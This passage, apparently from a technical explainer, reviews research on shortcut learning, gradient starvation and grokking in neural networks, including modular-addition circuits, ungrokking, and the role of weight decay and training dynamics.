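| Core margin γc | Best spurious margin γs | Lead on conflict examples |
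|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| 1 | 1.57 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 1.28 | +0.72 |
| 5 | 1.11 | +3.89 |
| 15 | 1.10 | +13.90 |

The network's answers on conflict examples change from wrong to right when the core margin passes about 1.42. After that, the shortcut no longer changes any answers, but it still affects the network's confidence.

Qiu and colleagues write that the best spurious margin tends to 0 as the core margin grows without limit, but their loss gives a late value of half of log(λ/(1 − λ)). In the limit, the loss is zero for any finite spurious margin, so 0 is one of many equally good values. Other parts of the paper agree better with the derivation here. Their numerical solution starts from the same value as the derivation at γc = 0, and they conclude that, at high λ, the spurious weights tend to settle at "significant values" even after the network has learned the core feature confidently.

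Training keeps the shortcut because it makes the network more confident on nine examples out of ten. With a core margin of γc = 5 and no shortcut, the network already gets every example right and the loss is about 0.0067. Adding the shortcut at its best strength reduces the loss to 0.0040. At larger core margins the shortcut still cuts the loss by close to 40%, but the absolute reduction is very small because the loss is already tiny. Weight decay preserves some of this benefit by limiting how large the core margin grows, but it also penalises the weights that produce the shortcut.

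Training may also be slow to weaken a shortcut that has become too strong. Suppose the core margin has reached 5, but the spurious margin γs is still at its early value of 2.2. The best value is now 1.1, half its current value. However, the slope of the loss with respect to γs is only about 0.005, which is about 80 times smaller than the slope of 0.4 that first built the shortcut at the start of training, when both margins were zero.

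The same formula helps explain the earlier experiments. At λ = 0.6, the best spurious margin is only 0.41 at first and 0.20 later, which fits the finding that the spurious subnetwork shrank at weak correlations. On balanced data (λ = 0.5), the best margin is zero at every stage, which is why retraining the last layer on such data reduces the weights on spurious neurons.

### How a shortcut slows down the core feature

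A shortcut also affects how quickly the network learns the robust mechanism. Training changes each weight in proportion to the *gradient*, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. With cross-entropy loss, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct answer, so examples the network already confidently gets right contribute very little.

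Qiu and colleagues used this to calculate how much a fully learned shortcut slows the start of core learning:

1. The shortcut is at its best early strength, so the network gives the correct answer a probability of λ on ordinary examples and 1 − λ on conflict examples.
2. The shortfalls are therefore 1 − λ on ordinary examples and λ on conflict examples.
3. Ordinary examples make up a share λ of the data and conflict examples a share 1 − λ. The average shortfall is λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).
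4. Without the correlation, the network would start with a probability of one half on every example, so the average shortfall would be ½.
5. Dividing one by the other gives 4λ(1 − λ).

The gradient for the core feature is 0.36 times what it would be without the correlation at λ = 0.9, and about 0.04 times at λ = 0.99. At λ = 0.9, conflict examples make up a tenth of the data but supply half of the core feature's gradient.

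The slowdown becomes milder as the network learns the core feature. For a large core margin, Qiu and colleagues' formula for this later stage simplifies to 2√(λ(1 − λ)), which is 0.6 at λ = 0.9.

To measure the slowdown, they trained networks on parities and staircase functions and counted the epochs (fixed amounts of training) until the network's answers correlated at 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data. This number changed little until λ reached about 0.8, then rose sharply.

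The formula has a similar shape. Its value is 0.96 at λ = 0.6 and 0.64 at λ = 0.8, then drops quickly. But it describes the gradient at one stage of training, so it can't be converted directly into a total training time.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the threshold. One is that the spurious feature's initial gradient is proportional to λ − ½, so it exceeds the core feature's gradient only when the correlation is strong enough. The other is that a shortcut is harder to unlearn at high λ.

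The complexity of the spurious feature also affects how quickly the network learns the core feature. In the parity task, the spurious feature's advantage in initial gradient grows exponentially with the difference in length between the two parities. A simpler spurious feature reaches full strength sooner, so the network spends more of its training learning the core feature at the reduced rate. But even spurious features almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning of the core feature.

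Qiu and colleagues' analysis also suggests why the network builds a second subnetwork instead of converting the first. In a neuron dominated by spurious inputs, the core inputs are too weak to affect whether the neuron is active. In the parity task, the average gradient on each of its core weights is then zero, so the neuron can't start to learn the core feature. These neurons take up part of the network's capacity, and Qiu and colleagues warn that a small network might never learn the core feature.

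All these results assume that the spurious subnetwork is already at its best strength. The analysis of the later stage also assumes that the core subnetwork gives the same margin on every example. Qiu and colleagues did not prove that ordinary training leads to these conditions.

### Gradient starvation

In the extreme case, a shortcut can remove almost all of the gradient that the network needs to learn another feature. This effect is called *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how common features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength.

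Suppose the network learns one feature quickly. As that feature raises the correct answer's logit lead on an example from 4 to 8, the example's contribution to the gradient becomes about 50 times smaller. A second feature might predict the label just as well, but there is now almost no gradient left to train it.

*Gradient Starvation* demonstrated this with points on a plane. The two classes formed curved shapes, and a network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to some points. Longer training didn't restore the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay or a different optimiser or architecture.

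The paper defines starvation as follows. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the network's final response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens when feature 1 is stronger than feature 2 and the examples contain a mixture of both. The proof includes weight decay and describes the end of training, so starvation isn't only a delay in learning feature 2.

However, the proof covers only two features and two classes. It also uses the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), an approximation for extremely wide networks whose internal features barely change during training.

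The proposed remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the logits:

L = L_cross-entropy + α · ½‖ŷ‖²

Here ŷ is the list of the network's logits on the training examples. Very large logits now increase the penalty by more than they reduce the rest of the loss, so the network can't keep lowering its loss by strengthening the dominant feature. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary again.

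Qiu and colleagues' formula is consistent with starvation at λ = 1, where 4λ(1 − λ) is zero. With no conflict examples, a strong enough shortcut leaves no gradient for the core feature. But the best spurious margin is infinite at λ = 1, and the network approaches it only gradually, so it may learn an easy core feature first. This could explain why networks trained on Dominoes images at λ = 1 learned to distinguish 7s from 9s but showed no clear sign of learning to distinguish cars from trucks.

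Starvation isn't always harmful. *Gradient Starvation* points out that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is as reliable in the test data as in the training data.

### Predictivity and availability

So far the explanation has relied mainly on λ, but networks can also prefer one of two equally reliable features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

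The researchers built artificial data in which they could vary a feature's availability and predictivity independently. Each example had a core feature and a shortcut feature, and the core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. They combined both features into a list of 100 numbers. To make the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity, they multiplied its signal by a larger factor.

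Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible here, because the core feature is imperfect and the shortcut can add information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data and defined *shortcut bias* as how much more the network relies on the shortcut than that classifier does.

When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. They preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, if the difference in availability was large enough. For example, networks had a shortcut bias when the shortcut was 85% predictive and its signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

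The researchers found the same effect in images. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape carried one of the features. An 18-layer image network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

Availability is related to circuit efficiency. If a shortcut feature's signal is 64 times as strong as another feature's, a network can produce the same logit from the shortcut with input weights 1/64 as large. Weight decay would then favour the shortcut, just as it favours the generalising circuit in modular addition when that circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same logits.

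But the smaller weights needed for a strong signal can't fully explain shortcut bias. Linear networks also need smaller weights for a strong signal, yet Hermann and colleagues found that these networks had relatively little shortcut bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear neurons was enough to produce the bias. They also proved, using the NTK and further approximations, that the bias is absent from two-layer linear networks but present in two-layer networks with a common type of nonlinear neuron.

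The measure of strength in *Gradient Starvation* has been criticised for mixing predictivity with availability. But the two may be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label increased. It also found that its measure of availability can't detect a shortcut that the network learns after another one.

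These findings don't directly contradict each other. Hermann and colleagues set availability by changing how strongly a feature appears in the input, whereas the 2026 paper estimated it from labelled training data. But if the 2026 result holds more widely, a higher λ favours a shortcut both by making it a better predictor and by making it easier for the network to learn.

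## How does longer training turn a memorising network into a generalising one?

A network that has memorised its training data already gets every training answer right, so it isn't obvious why further training would change how it works. The best-understood case is addition modulo 113. Researchers worked out how a network does this addition after grokking, traced that computation back through training, and found that the generalising circuit begins to form thousands of passes through the training data before test accuracy rises.

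Power and colleagues found early clues in networks trained on tasks such as combining rearrangements of five items. On that task, networks learned the training data within about 1,000 to 10,000 steps, but took much longer to generalise when data were scarce. With about 25–30% of the table of combinations used for training, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes they tried. When they plotted the final-layer weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers formed a circle.

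### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm behind this circle. To add a and b, the network does the following:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a becomes a point at angle wa, with coordinates x_a = cos(wa) and y_a = sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the *frequency*. At k = 1, the circle works like a clock face with 113 positions. At k = 14, going up by one number moves the point 14 positions.
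2. It adds the two angles. If the point for b has coordinates x_b and y_b, the point at the combined angle w(a + b) has these coordinates:

   x = x_a·x_b − y_a·y_b

   y = y_a·x_b + x_a·y_b

3. It compares this point with the point for every possible answer c, by computing the score

   x·x_c + y·y_c

This score is the cosine of the angle between the two points, w(a + b − c), so it equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. The network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the same point. At k = 1, for example, 100 + 50 is one full turn plus 37 positions, so the answer is 37.

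One frequency is not enough in practice, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network therefore used five frequencies and added up the results. The table shows how the sum separates the right answer from two wrong ones, with values calculated from the formula by weighting all five frequencies equally.

| Frequency k | Right answer | Answer 8 too high | Answer 16 too high |
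|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. The five cosine waves explained 95% of the variation in the logits, and removing everything else from the logits reduced the loss by 70%. When they blocked the signals that carry these waves to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. So after grokking, the output relied almost entirely on this circuit. Four more networks with the same design learned the same algorithm but used different frequencies.

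### The circuit forms before test accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for those frequencies earlier in training. They defined two *progress measures*, which track how far a circuit has developed even while accuracy stays the same.

*Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. It measures how well the generalising circuit works by itself, and so whether the circuit is present. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting those five frequencies. It measures how well the network can answer those pairs without the circuit, so a rise means that the network has come to rely on the circuit for them.

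The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

Training accuracy is already perfect during circuit formation, but the network gradually shifts from recalling its training answers to computing them by addition. On new pairs, the memorising circuit still contributes large, wrong logits that hide the output of the addition circuit. Keeping only the key frequencies during this period improved accuracy by removing this interference. Test accuracy jumps in the cleanup phase, when training removes most of what the network had memorised.

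Varma and colleagues saw the same order of events in a run they picked at random. By about step 1,500, the generalising circuit contributed more than the memorising one to the correct answer's logit. Test loss started to fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

Researchers must know the final algorithm before they can calculate these measures, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when grokking would happen. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes two related measures for other operations, some of which have no known formula to look for. One tracks whether a few frequencies dominate the weights, and works well for addition. The other tracks whether the weights favour sines over cosines or the reverse, and works better for multiplication.

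### Three ingredients

The progress measures show what happens during grokking but not why it happens. Varma and colleagues explain it with three ingredients:

1. The task has both a generalising circuit and a memorising circuit, and each gives the right answers on the training data.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

The network first memorises, because that is faster. As the generalising circuit develops, weight decay favours it over the memorising one, although the theorem in the previous section allows some of the memorising circuit to survive.

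Varma and colleagues tested whether these ingredients are enough in the simulation described earlier, where both circuits are fixed tables. They made each circuit's strength the product of two numbers to control how fast it grew. Training changes each number in proportion to the other, so a small starting value slows growth. In both circuits, one number started at 0, so the circuit had zero strength. The other started at 0.005 for the generalising circuit and at 1 for the memorising circuit.

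The generalising circuit started to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, and then largely replaced the memorising one. When the researchers made the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, test loss never fell. When both circuits could grow equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss, without a delay. The simulation therefore produced grokking only with all three ingredients. But Varma and colleagues assumed in the simulation that generalising circuits are slow to learn, and they leave open why.

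### Why more data favours the rule

The second ingredient depends on the amount of training data. Suppose researchers add one more pair of numbers to the training set. A circuit that adds correctly already gives the right answer for this pair, so its weights don't need to change. A memorising circuit has to store one more answer, so it needs larger weights to keep its other logits as high as before. So memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while adding stays equally efficient.

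For a handful of examples, memorising is probably more efficient than generalising. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a *critical dataset size* at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. Training should favour the generalising circuit well above that size and the memorising circuit well below it.

Nanda and colleagues had already found a similar pattern. Their networks grokked when trained on 30–50% of the pairs. They generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more, and did not generalise within 40,000 passes when trained on 10% or 20%. They also generalised immediately with a modulus of 401, where 30% of the pairs is about 48,000 examples.

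With a modulus of 53, the same 30% is only about 840 examples. These networks never generalised at the usual weight decay, but they did at five times that strength. This seems to conflict with Varma and colleagues' prediction that the critical dataset size, like the balance between the circuits, doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay. But stronger weight decay can speed up the transition, so the networks with weaker weight decay might have generalised eventually.

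### Measuring efficiency

To test their account of efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of the two circuits. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. They trained others on large datasets and checked that the cosine waves made up more than 95% of the size of the logits.

As predicted, the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce logits of a given size when trained on larger datasets, while the generalising networks needed about the same norm at every dataset size. However, efficiency varied considerably between runs, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

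Memorising random answers is also an imperfect stand-in for memorising real sums. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (*A Tale of Two Circuits*, 2023) found that networks learning modular addition did better than chance on new pairs even before grokking. The networks' accuracy matched the share of test pairs whose reverse was in the training set, so they had apparently learned that 8 + 5 and 5 + 8 have the same answer, and memorised the rest. A network can't use this shortcut when the answers are completely random, so experiments with random answers may overstate how much it has to memorise in real addition.

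### Ungrokking

If the amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient, then removing data should be able to reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, which they named *ungrokking*, before they observed it.

In one experiment, networks trained on the full addition table until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on only a small part of it. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but if the remaining part was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though the networks had earlier been trained on the right answers to all the test pairs.

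Networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Ungrokking is a special case in which the researchers removed examples without adding new ones. The experiments also confirmed two more specific predictions of the efficiency account. Test accuracy dropped sharply around a particular dataset size rather than declining steadily as the data shrank, and that size was almost the same for every strength of weight decay.

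Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, including other modular operations and combinations of permutations. Many of the networks ungrokked, and on most tasks the strength of weight decay again barely affected where the drop occurred. These results are strong evidence for the efficiency account, because we would not expect them if longer training simply led to better solutions.

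### Semi-grokking and the effect of history

Near the critical dataset size, neither circuit has a clear advantage, and the theory does not predict whether the network ends up with one or a mixture of both. To find out, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples.

At least six of them ended with middling test accuracy (semi-grokking), one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of passes before they generalised completely. This may be because training found a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient than the last but slower to learn.

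The dataset size at which a network reaches a given accuracy also depends on its training history. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked on the full table kept about 70% with 800–1,000. This suggests that the task and the network's design don't fully determine the critical dataset size.

Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds. They also found that networks starting from a grokked state reached a lower training loss than networks starting from random weights on the same small datasets. So efficiency may determine which solution is best, but training from scratch doesn't always reach it.

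### A few neurons take over

The evidence so far separates the two circuits by their outputs. Merrill and colleagues examined whether the circuits also use different neurons. They used a parity task like those in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, but with only one rule to learn, the product of 3 out of 40 entries. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples.

At each stage of training, researchers removed neurons one by one, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, to find the smallest group that still gave the same answers as the full network. This group was large before grokking, but afterwards it contained only six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

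These numbers make sense for this task because three entries can take eight combinations of signs, so eight neurons can each detect one. Merrill and colleagues also proved that six neurons are enough. They don't claim to have confirmed that the networks work this way.

The researchers then traced these neurons back through training. The neurons' weights were about as large as those of other neurons until shortly before grokking, then grew rapidly while most of the other weights shrank. Meanwhile, the small group became able to reproduce the full network's answers, and the rest of the network became less able to. The generalising circuit therefore seems to form in a largely separate group of neurons, as the core circuit did in Qiu and colleagues' networks.

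The result also shows that the overall parameter norm can be a misleading measure, because it can fall as the network generalises even while the weights of the generalising circuit grow.

### How model size affects the competition

Varma and colleagues varied the amount of data but used only one network size. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied both, again using modular addition. They varied network size by changing a transformer's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each symbol.

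Wider networks needed less data to generalise. Networks of width 64 had nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 training examples, while those of width 32 needed 4,000. The researchers interpret this as a smaller critical dataset size for larger networks. However, generalising takes much longer when data are scarce, so a network that hasn't generalised by the end of training may only need more training. These thresholds are therefore less direct evidence about efficiency than the measurements of parameter norm.

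A larger network can also memorise more. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by training networks on random answers for the whole addition table. They combined the two effects into four cases:

| Case | Amount of training data | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the network can memorise | It memorises some examples, then starts to generalise while training accuracy is still imperfect |
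| Grokking | Little enough to memorise, but above the critical size | It memorises everything, then generalises |
| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical size | It memorises everything, then generalises partially |
| Ungrokking | Below the critical size | It memorises everything and doesn't generalise |

The authors use "ungrokking" here for networks that never generalised, whereas Varma and colleagues use it for networks that generalised and then stopped.

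In progression, generalising doesn't depend on weight decay in the same way. A width-8 network could not memorise 3,000 examples, so its cross-entropy loss stayed high until it learned the rule. Its parameter norm rose as it generalised, whereas the norm of a width-64 network fell when it grokked the same number of examples. A network can therefore learn a rule either because weight decay penalises memorising more or because the network is too small to memorise the examples.

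As a result, making a network larger doesn't always improve its test accuracy. With 2,600 examples, the smallest networks generalised to some extent, but those with widths between 24 and 40 could memorise every example and scored zero on new pairs. Even wider networks began to generalise again. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, accuracy rose steadily with width.

### Can grokking happen without weight decay?

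The main objection to the efficiency account is that it depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient-based training may itself favour solutions with smaller weights and that weight decay adds to this effect, which would explain why grokking happens without weight decay but takes longer.

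The kind of restraint on the weights also matters. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and their networks grokked at two of the three settings they tried. They then tried penalising the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, which encourages a network to use few neurons, and none of the networks grokked. They suggest that the addition algorithm has to be spread across many neurons. If so, which circuit is more efficient depends on what training penalises.

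A more recent finding suggests that networks without weight decay may instead fail to grok because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the standard 32-bit format, adding e^(−17) to 1 gives exactly 1. So in a task with two answers, once the correct logit leads by about 17 on a training example, the computer rounds the probability of the correct answer to 1. That example then no longer provides a gradient to raise the correct logit.

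*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that this rounding error, which it names *softmax collapse*, can stop training before the network generalises. When the researchers switched to more precise 64-bit calculation, training could continue for longer and test performance improved further. When they instead replaced the exponential function in the probability formula with one that grows more slowly, networks grokked on several standard tasks without weight decay or any other regularisation. The paper concludes that a falling weight norm is not necessary for grokking.

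Weight decay keeps the logits small, which also prevents rounding errors. The earlier networks that didn't grok without weight decay may therefore have stopped learning because of rounding errors, not because they had no reason to prefer the more efficient circuit. Rounding errors don't explain ungrokking, though, because those networks did have weight decay, and the amount of data determined whether they kept generalising.

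### Lazy and rich training

Another theory concerns why generalising is slow. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue that a network groks when it first fits its training data mainly by combining the internal features it started with, which hardly change (*lazy* training), and only later changes those features to suit the task (*rich* training).

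According to their theory, the delay occurs when the network starts in the lazy regime, its initial features are poorly suited to the task, and the dataset is large enough for the network to generalise eventually but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

The theory implies that researchers can remove the delay by making training rich from the start. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models, lists several ways to do this, such as starting with smaller weights or scaling down the network's output. It reports that Kumar and colleagues confirmed experimentally that such changes eliminate the delay in various settings.

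Liu and colleagues had earlier given a related explanation based on the size of the weights. They argue that a network can fit its training data with almost any sufficiently large weight norm, but does well on test data only when the norm is in a middle range. If its weights start out too large, it fits the training data quickly and generalises later, when the norm has fallen into that range. Varma and colleagues reply that large starting weights can slow generalisation, but that something else must cause the delay in tasks like modular addition.

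The two theories are therefore partly compatible. Lazy training could explain why the generalising circuit develops slowly, and efficiency could explain why the network eventually relies on it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a process that combines these ideas. The network first moves quickly to a lazy solution that fits the training data, then slowly through other solutions that fit equally well, towards one with a smaller norm. The paper also reviews earlier work which found that, without weight decay, the shift to generalisation tends to be later and less sharp.

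Neither theory covers every case. Miller and colleagues found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts the value for a new input from the known values of similar inputs. These models aren't neural networks, so a theory based on how networks learn internal features can't explain all grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that changes in weight norm often accompany grokking, but that it is unclear whether they cause it.

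### Representation and readout

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that training changes abruptly from lazy to rich. The researchers divide a network into its *representation*, the numbers that reach the final layer, and its *readout*, the final layer itself. In one method, similar to last-layer retraining, they refit the final layer at different points in training and compare its accuracy with the network's own.

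They applied these methods to modular addition, combinations of permutations, and parities. In all three, the representation improved gradually from early in training, well before test accuracy jumped. The final layer adapted faster and overfitted the training examples. On this account, test accuracy stays low because the final layer adjusts to the training data before the representation is good enough for the network to generalise.

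This agrees with the evidence from progress measures that useful structure develops before the jump, and it doesn't require researchers to know the algorithm. But it doesn't show that a complete generalising circuit, including its connections to the output, is present early. Restricted loss is more informative on this point because it uses the logits from the network's own final layer.

Chou and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which Liu and colleagues had induced grokking on images of handwritten digits. They found that the unusual training settings made the representation worse early in training, so the apparent delay in generalisation was an artefact of those settings. A late rise in test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a generalising circuit has replaced a memorising one.

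### From arithmetic to language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and tasks with an exact rule. Some comes from tasks closer to what language models do. Chou and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who reported grokking in transformers trained on two-step reasoning.

In grokking experiments, a network trains on the same small dataset thousands of times, whereas *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, mostly uses new text. Nanda and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by training a transformer to add five-digit numbers. There are 10 billion possible pairs, so when they drew new random pairs at every step, the same pair almost never appeared twice. Training and test loss fell together, with no grokking. When they limited the training data to 700 examples, the network grokked.

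They found the same with two other tasks. One required the network to recognise that part of a sequence was repeating and predict what came next, which is also useful for predicting text. With new data at every step, the network still learned this ability suddenly, but without memorising first. So a language model that suddenly gains an ability during pretraining hasn't necessarily grokked.

Pretraining also combines many tasks. Varma and colleagues expect language models to contain many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. Their explanation of the sharp jump assumes no circuits between a fast, inefficient group and a slow, efficient one. If a language model has many intermediate circuits, it might move from memorising to generalising gradually.

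A language model has to memorise some facts, such as people's dates of birth, because no rule predicts them. Huang and colleagues imitated this by training networks on modular addition and a second task with random answers. Networks trained on both tasks had to be about 1,570 times as large as those trained on addition alone before they did well on new addition problems. They suggest that memorising the random answers used up capacity that smaller networks needed for the addition circuit. They also propose that this competition could explain why some abilities appear only in large language models, but they tested the idea only on artificial tasks.

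## Does longer training always favour the robust mechanism?

In modular addition, longer training favours the generalising circuit because memorising requires larger weights with every extra example, while the generalising circuit does not. This reasoning doesn't carry over to shortcuts, because a shortcut is also a compact rule. A network that classifies birds by their background needs about the same weights for a million photographs as for a thousand. So weight decay won't necessarily remove a shortcut, and it may even favour one if the background is easier to detect than the bird.

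A network that relies on the shortcut can get conflict examples right only by storing them as exceptions, and each exception adds to the weights, just as each memorised sum does. A training set of 10,000 items contains 500 exceptions at λ = 0.95 but only 10 at λ = 0.999.

Suppose that replacing the shortcut with the core rule takes as much extra weight as storing 100 exceptions. This invented figure illustrates how the balance depends on λ. The core rule takes less weight than the shortcut plus its stored exceptions once the training set contains more than 100 conflict examples.

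| λ | Exceptions in 10,000 items | Training set above which the core rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 0 | None |

If this is right, more data from the same source will eventually make memorising less efficient than generalising, but it will disfavour a shortcut only if it includes more examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

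The comparison is an inference from Varma and colleagues' efficiency account, which they tested on memorisation, not shortcuts. It is also a simplification, because some exceptions may be harder to store than others, and a wide network may store them easily. A network that sees each example only once can't store exceptions at all, so the conflict examples raise its loss. Even where the core rule handles conflict examples more efficiently, the shortcut may stay in the network alongside it.

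### One law for grokking and shortcuts?

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, make a much stronger claim. In this preprint, two researchers at the company Clevix argue that grokking and the move from shortcuts to core features follow the same law. In both cases, they say, weight decay slowly shrinks the network's weights until it leaves a solution with a large norm for one with a small norm. Up to a constant factor, the delay is

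T ≈ (1/ηα) · log(V_shortcut / V_core)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and α is the strength of weight decay. V_shortcut and V_core are the squared norms of the shortcut and core solutions. In grokking, the shortcut is memorisation.

The formula comes from a simple argument. Once the network fits its training data, the cross-entropy loss hardly changes the weights, so weight decay is the main influence left. Each step then shrinks the squared norm by a fraction of roughly ηα. With η = 0.001, α = 0.1 and a shortcut solution whose squared norm is ten times that of the robust solution, the delay is about 2.3/0.0001, or 23,000 steps. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay. The paper also predicts that the shortcut will persist under weak weight decay and that very strong weight decay will stop the network from learning much.

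The argument works only if the shortcut solution has the larger norm, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it does. Its definitions give the shortcut the larger norm, on the grounds that a shortcut puts large weights on a few inputs. But its explanation of why a network finds the shortcut first gives the shortcut the smaller norm, as does its discussion of language models. If that were true, the logarithm would be negative and weight decay would push the network towards the shortcut. The calculation with exceptions suggests that either solution can have the larger norm, depending on the number of conflict examples.

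Truong and Truong tested the law on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders. Each of the ten classes had its own border colour, which appeared on 95% of that class's training images. They trained a small image network for 200 epochs at each of seven strengths of weight decay, then tested it on images without borders.

| Weight decay α | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | 58–69% |
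| 0.05–0.3 | 55–58% |
| 0.5–1.0 | 26–44% |

Accuracy was highest under weak weight decay, where the theory predicts the network will keep relying on the border. A figure caption in the paper says that accuracy peaked at intermediate weight decay, which doesn't match these numbers. The delay was also not proportional to 1/α. The authors report a correlation of −0.43 and accept that this prediction failed.

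They also varied λ at a fixed weight decay of 0.1. Accuracy without borders fell from 78.2% at λ = 0.5 to 58.5% at λ = 0.95, and to 10.2%, about chance, at λ = 1. This agrees with their theory, but also with any account in which the network learns the core feature because of conflict examples.

The best evidence for the theory comes from a larger network, ResNet-18. With batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling the signals inside a network, accuracy was 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7% at weight decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Without batch normalisation, it was 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5%. In both cases accuracy peaked at the middle weight decay, as predicted. However, with a different kind of normalisation, the norm fell by about as much (67%, against 66% with batch normalisation) but accuracy was only 50.5%. The paper concludes that a shrinking norm is necessary but not sufficient.

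The law did worse on the standard shortcut datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 10% at every strength of weight decay. On CelebA, where the task was to detect smiling and the spurious feature was blond hair, worst-group accuracy fell slightly as weight decay increased, from 89.1% to 87.0%. The paper attributes these failures to a lack of *clean norm separation*, the condition that the size of the weights closely tracks which of the two solutions the network is using.

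That condition might be correct, but researchers need to test it on new datasets, deciding in advance whether each one meets it. The paper reports a close fit to the law for modular arithmetic but leaves most of the details to another paper. The evidence for the law therefore comes mainly from a task where the alternative to the rule is memorisation, and the shortcut experiments give little reason to extend the law beyond such tasks.

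### When a shortcut gets a head start

Conflict examples push a network towards the core feature even without weight decay, but they may do so too slowly. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for one artificial task.

Each input is a list of d entries, each either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule called *exclusive or* (XOR). Neither entry predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the spurious feature, which matches the label on a fraction λ of the examples. The network can use it just by giving it a large weight.

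The proof follows the network's weights through training:

1. From the first steps, the third entry predicts the label by itself, so its weights get a strong push. The push on the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of about √d.
2. Both sets of weights then grow at similar percentage rates, so the shortcut keeps its lead.
3. Soon the network answers ordinary examples confidently using the third entry, and gradient starvation almost stops the XOR weights from growing.

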